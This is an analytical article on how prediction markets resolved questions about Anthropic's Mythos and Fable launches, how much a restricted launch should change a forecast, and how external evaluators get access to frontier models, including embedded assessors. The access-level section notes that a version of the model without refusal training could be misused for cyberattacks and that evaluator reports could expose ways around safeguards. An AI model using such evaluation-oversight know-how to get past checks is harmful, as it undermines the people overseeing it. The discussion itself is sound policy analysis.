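Polymarket and Kalshi, two exchanges where people bet real money on events, both had questions about when Anthropic would release Mythos to the public. Neither exchange counted a closed beta as a public release, so the launch of Project Glasswing in April did not settle the questions. Fable 5 launched to the public on 9 June, but the exchanges treated it differently.

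Polymarket's rules for the 9 June question accepted any model that Anthropic officially described as "Mythos-class". Anthropic called Fable 5 that in its announcement, and the question resolved Yes. The "Mythos-class" clause mattered because a May version of Polymarket's rules, preserved by Struct, required either the name "Claude Mythos" or confirmation that the model was the one in the leak. Fable 5 did not have that name, and people could have disputed whether it was the leaked model.

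Kalshi's contracts on whether Mythos would be released by 15 June, 1 July, 1 August and 1 September all settled No, according to *Anthropic Mythos Release Date Odds* (Hari, 2026). The question required "a model called Mythos", and one available only to subscribers to an expensive plan would have counted. Mythos 5 didn't qualify because only approved organisations could use it, and Fable 5, which was public, didn't qualify because of its name.

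On 3 June, traders gave a 68% chance of a release before August, according to ClearMarket's *Will Anthropic release Mythos by 2025?* (2026). That chance had risen to 89% by the launch, then fell to 7% within the day, according to Octagon AI (2026), whose list of deadlines matches Kalshi's. The price collapsed on the day the public first got a model of this class, so anyone using it to measure AI progress would have drawn the opposite of the right conclusion.

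The early prices were also unreliable because some contradicted each other. On 3 June, traders put the chance of a release before November at 94% and before January at 89%, although any release before November is also before January. Those two contracts had attracted less than $15,000 of trading combined.

The same division reappeared on 1 September, when Anthropic released Fable 5.1. A second Kalshi question, about the next Mythos-class model, resolved Yes because it also counted the name Fable. The older question stayed open because Mythos 5.1 was restricted. Hari roughly estimated the two uncertainties separately, with an 85% chance of another launch in this class by the end of the year and a one-in-four chance that such a launch would put the Mythos name on a public product. Multiplying them gave the older question about a 21% chance of a Yes. This is a sensible way to forecast any restricted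 model, although the "one in four" was a guess.

Some questions avoid the problem of names by asking about ability. One on Manifold asks when the public will get a model that matches Mythos Preview on at least three of five programming benchmarks. A model counts as public if users in at least the United States can get it through an API or consumer product without a waitlist. The question uses the model's release date, not the later date when a leaderboard accepts its scores. But it excludes scores that developers report themselves, so a model could meet the standard for months without settling the question if nobody submitted it to the official leaderboards.

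Other forecasting questions don't require a model to be publicly available. Metaculus, a site that collects probability forecasts, asked whether METR would estimate in 2026 that any model had a time horizon of at least three hours at 80% reliability. The summary in Manifold's *Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon* has no condition about availability. Blockchain News gave METR's figure for Mythos Preview as three hours and six minutes. If that is right, an early version of a model that the public never got was enough to settle the question.

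| Question | What had to happen | Effect of the Mythos and Fable launches |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket: Mythos by 9 June | Public release of a model named Mythos or described as Mythos-class | Yes, because of Fable 5 |
| Kalshi: public release of Mythos | Public release of a model called Mythos | No for the first four deadlines |
| Kalshi: next Mythos-class model | Public release of a new Mythos or Fable model | Yes, because of Fable 5.1 |
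| Metaculus: three hours at 80% | An estimate from METR | Mythos Preview could count without a public release |

The wording of a question's date can also change its answer. Fable 5 was public from 9 to 12 June and again from 1 July, so a question about whether it was available *by* 30 June would resolve Yes, but one about whether it was available *on* 30 June would resolve No. A later FutureSearch question about availability in May 2027 deals with this by excluding models under a government-ordered suspension, and it counts releases limited to Americans. Questions about time horizons also need to allow for slow measurement. Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* covers models released by 31 August but allows another two months for METR's results.

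### How much should a restricted launch change a forecast?

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a company's next model will be a large advance, defined beforehand as, say, six months ahead of the industry's trend. The company then announces the model for selected partners only. Suppose also that companies restrict large advances twice as often as other models, 60% of the time compared with 30%.

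Out of 100 such launches, 20 would be large advances. Companies would restrict 12 of those and 24 of the other 80, so large advances would make up 12 of the 36 restricted launches, or 33%.

Now an independent evaluator reports a strong result. If 60% of large advances but only 10% of other models would get such a result, then on average 7.2 of the 12 restricted large advances would get one, as would 2.4 of the other 24 models. The probability that the model is a large advance is now 7.2 ÷ (7.2 + 2.4), or 75%.

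This calculation is quicker with odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Restriction doubles the odds to 2 to 4, and the test then multiplies them by six, which gives 12 to 4.

| Evidence | Odds multiplied by | Probability of a large advance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 20% |
| Launch open to everyone | 0.57 | 12.5% |
| Restricted launch | 2 | 33% |
| Strong independent test alone | 6 | 60% |
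| Restricted launch and strong test | 12 | 75% |

The table includes the open launch because a forecaster who becomes more confident of a large advance when a launch is restricted must become less confident when a launch is open.

Restricted access alone is weak evidence of a large advance because companies also restrict ordinary models, and it gets weaker as the practice spreads. If companies restricted 90% of large advances and 75% of other models, a restricted launch would raise the probability of a large advance only from 20% to 23%. The true figures may well have been closer to these by the autumn of 2026, when both OpenAI and Google had given their flagship models to defenders first.

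The company's stated reason for restricting access and what it gives up by doing so matter too. Anthropic wrote in the system card for Mythos Preview that the model's "large increase in capabilities" had led it to decide against general availability. A company gives up more by withholding a model indefinitely than by delaying it for 13 days, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, so Anthropic's decision was probably stronger evidence. But if Anthropic lacked the capacity to serve the public, as sceptics suspected, it gave up less than it seemed to.

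Forecasters can also learn most from a restriction about the ability that prompted it. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, and the model turned out to be much further ahead of trend in cybersecurity than in general ability. In April, forecasters would have been wrong to raise their estimates of its legal or medical skill as much as their estimates of its hacking skill.

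Multiplying the odds by six after the restriction is justified only if the test adds new information. Suppose the company restricted the model because it did well on a security benchmark, and the evaluator then ran the same benchmark. The restriction already made a strong result likely, so the result might warrant a factor of two instead of six, which gives 50% instead of 75%. Likewise, the three time-horizon estimates for Mythos Preview were not three independent pieces of evidence, because they were all based on one system card.

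### Knowing which version was tested

A weak test result is hard to interpret without knowing which version of the model produced it. In the earlier estimate, the probability of a large advance after a restricted launch was 33%. If the evaluator tested the final version, and 40% of large advances and 90% of other models would disappoint in that test, a disappointing result lowers the probability to 18%. If the evaluator tested an unfinished checkpoint, perhaps 70% of large advances would disappoint, along with the same 90% of other models, and the result lowers the probability only to 28%.

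This was a practical problem with Mythos Preview. METR's and AISI's first results came from an early checkpoint, and so did the model's score on the CTI-REALM benchmark, as Alexander Barry pointed out in a comment on an analysis of the model. METR's label "early" was a good start, but a better record would give the checkpoint's date, the harness, the reasoning effort, the token limit and the active safeguards. A date and a list of settings reveal very little about how companies build their products, though companies may object that some of these details reveal too much.

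Retesting at general release would show whether the result still holds, and it need not take the one or two weeks of a full METR evaluation. An evaluator who kept the results for each task could rerun a few hundred short tasks and would probably notice a change as large as the ten points Fable 5 lost on Mercor's software tests. Staff would still have to do this in launch week, when they are also busy with other new models.

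### Deeper access and more time

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) try to specify the "appropriate" access that the EU's code of practice leaves undefined. They propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each including everything in the level before it.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Prompts and answers, raw chain of thought, several checkpoints, a version without refusal training, classifiers that evaluators can switch off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, the probabilities the model gives to each token, the classifiers' responses | The model's internal states, custom training objectives, direct access to the classifiers |
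| Information | The standing instructions given to the model, topics in its training data, details of its safeguards | How the company ran its own tests, tool and run-time settings | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal test reports |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suitable for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in ability | Very large jumps, when the release decision depends on the tests |

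AL1 would already deal with several problems outsiders had in 2026. An evaluator who can switch off the classifiers does not have to guess how much of a score comes from a fallback model. AL2 helps with rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous short answer 2% of the time, an evaluator can read that probability from the model instead of sampling 149 answers to be fairly sure of seeing one. Reading probabilities is much less useful for an agent that takes hundreds of steps, because no single token decides the outcome.

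Deeper access creates security risks. Evaluators could work out details of a model's architecture from its token probabilities, and someone with a version that never refuses could use it for a cyberattack. Evaluators who work with several companies might accidentally carry know-how from one to another. Each arrangement also takes up company staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can control most of these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, giving evaluators accounts that expire and sharing only what each person needs. They consider AL2 clearly feasible, but wrote in January that outside evaluators had not yet tried AL3's full access to internal states on a closed model.

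Their case is persuasive on security, but delay is harder to deal with. Twenty business days is four weeks, about twice the length of the GPT-5.6 preview and a third of the 12 weeks between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Companies have often allowed much less. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1. With one to three weeks, evaluators can usually find only the obvious weaknesses, because they lack time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. But if the company keeps training the model during a four-week test, the evaluators' thorough report may describe an outdated version. Deeper access can partly make up for a short test, but it is better to give evaluators a long period with an early checkpoint and then a short retest of the final one.

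Evaluators also need the right to publish what they find, but without limits they could reveal a working way around the safeguards before the company has fixed the flaw. A reasonable compromise is to let the company remove dangerous details and trade secrets, but not conclusions, and to have the evaluator list what was removed, as Lucas Sato did for METR's GPT-5 report.

### Evaluators inside the company

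In October 2026 Anthropic adopted something close to this compromise. It gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* compares them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

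These assessors appeal to forecasters mainly because they may see a model before any preview begins. They could report when the company finished training it, which would often be a better date for measuring progress than any that outsiders have. They could also confirm that the version in a published test was the one customers received. The company wouldn't have to publish the model's design for any of this, although it might not want rivals to know how far ahead its unreleased models are.

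Embedding also has drawbacks. It gives six more people employee-like access, and an attacker could try to steal their accounts. METR now works inside two rival companies, so know-how might pass between them. Assessors who spend months alongside a company's staff may become reluctant to embarrass them, a familiar worry about bank examiners. OpenAI's right to ask for delays could also matter a great deal to forecasters, because a two-week delay would have outlasted the entire GPT-5.6 preview.
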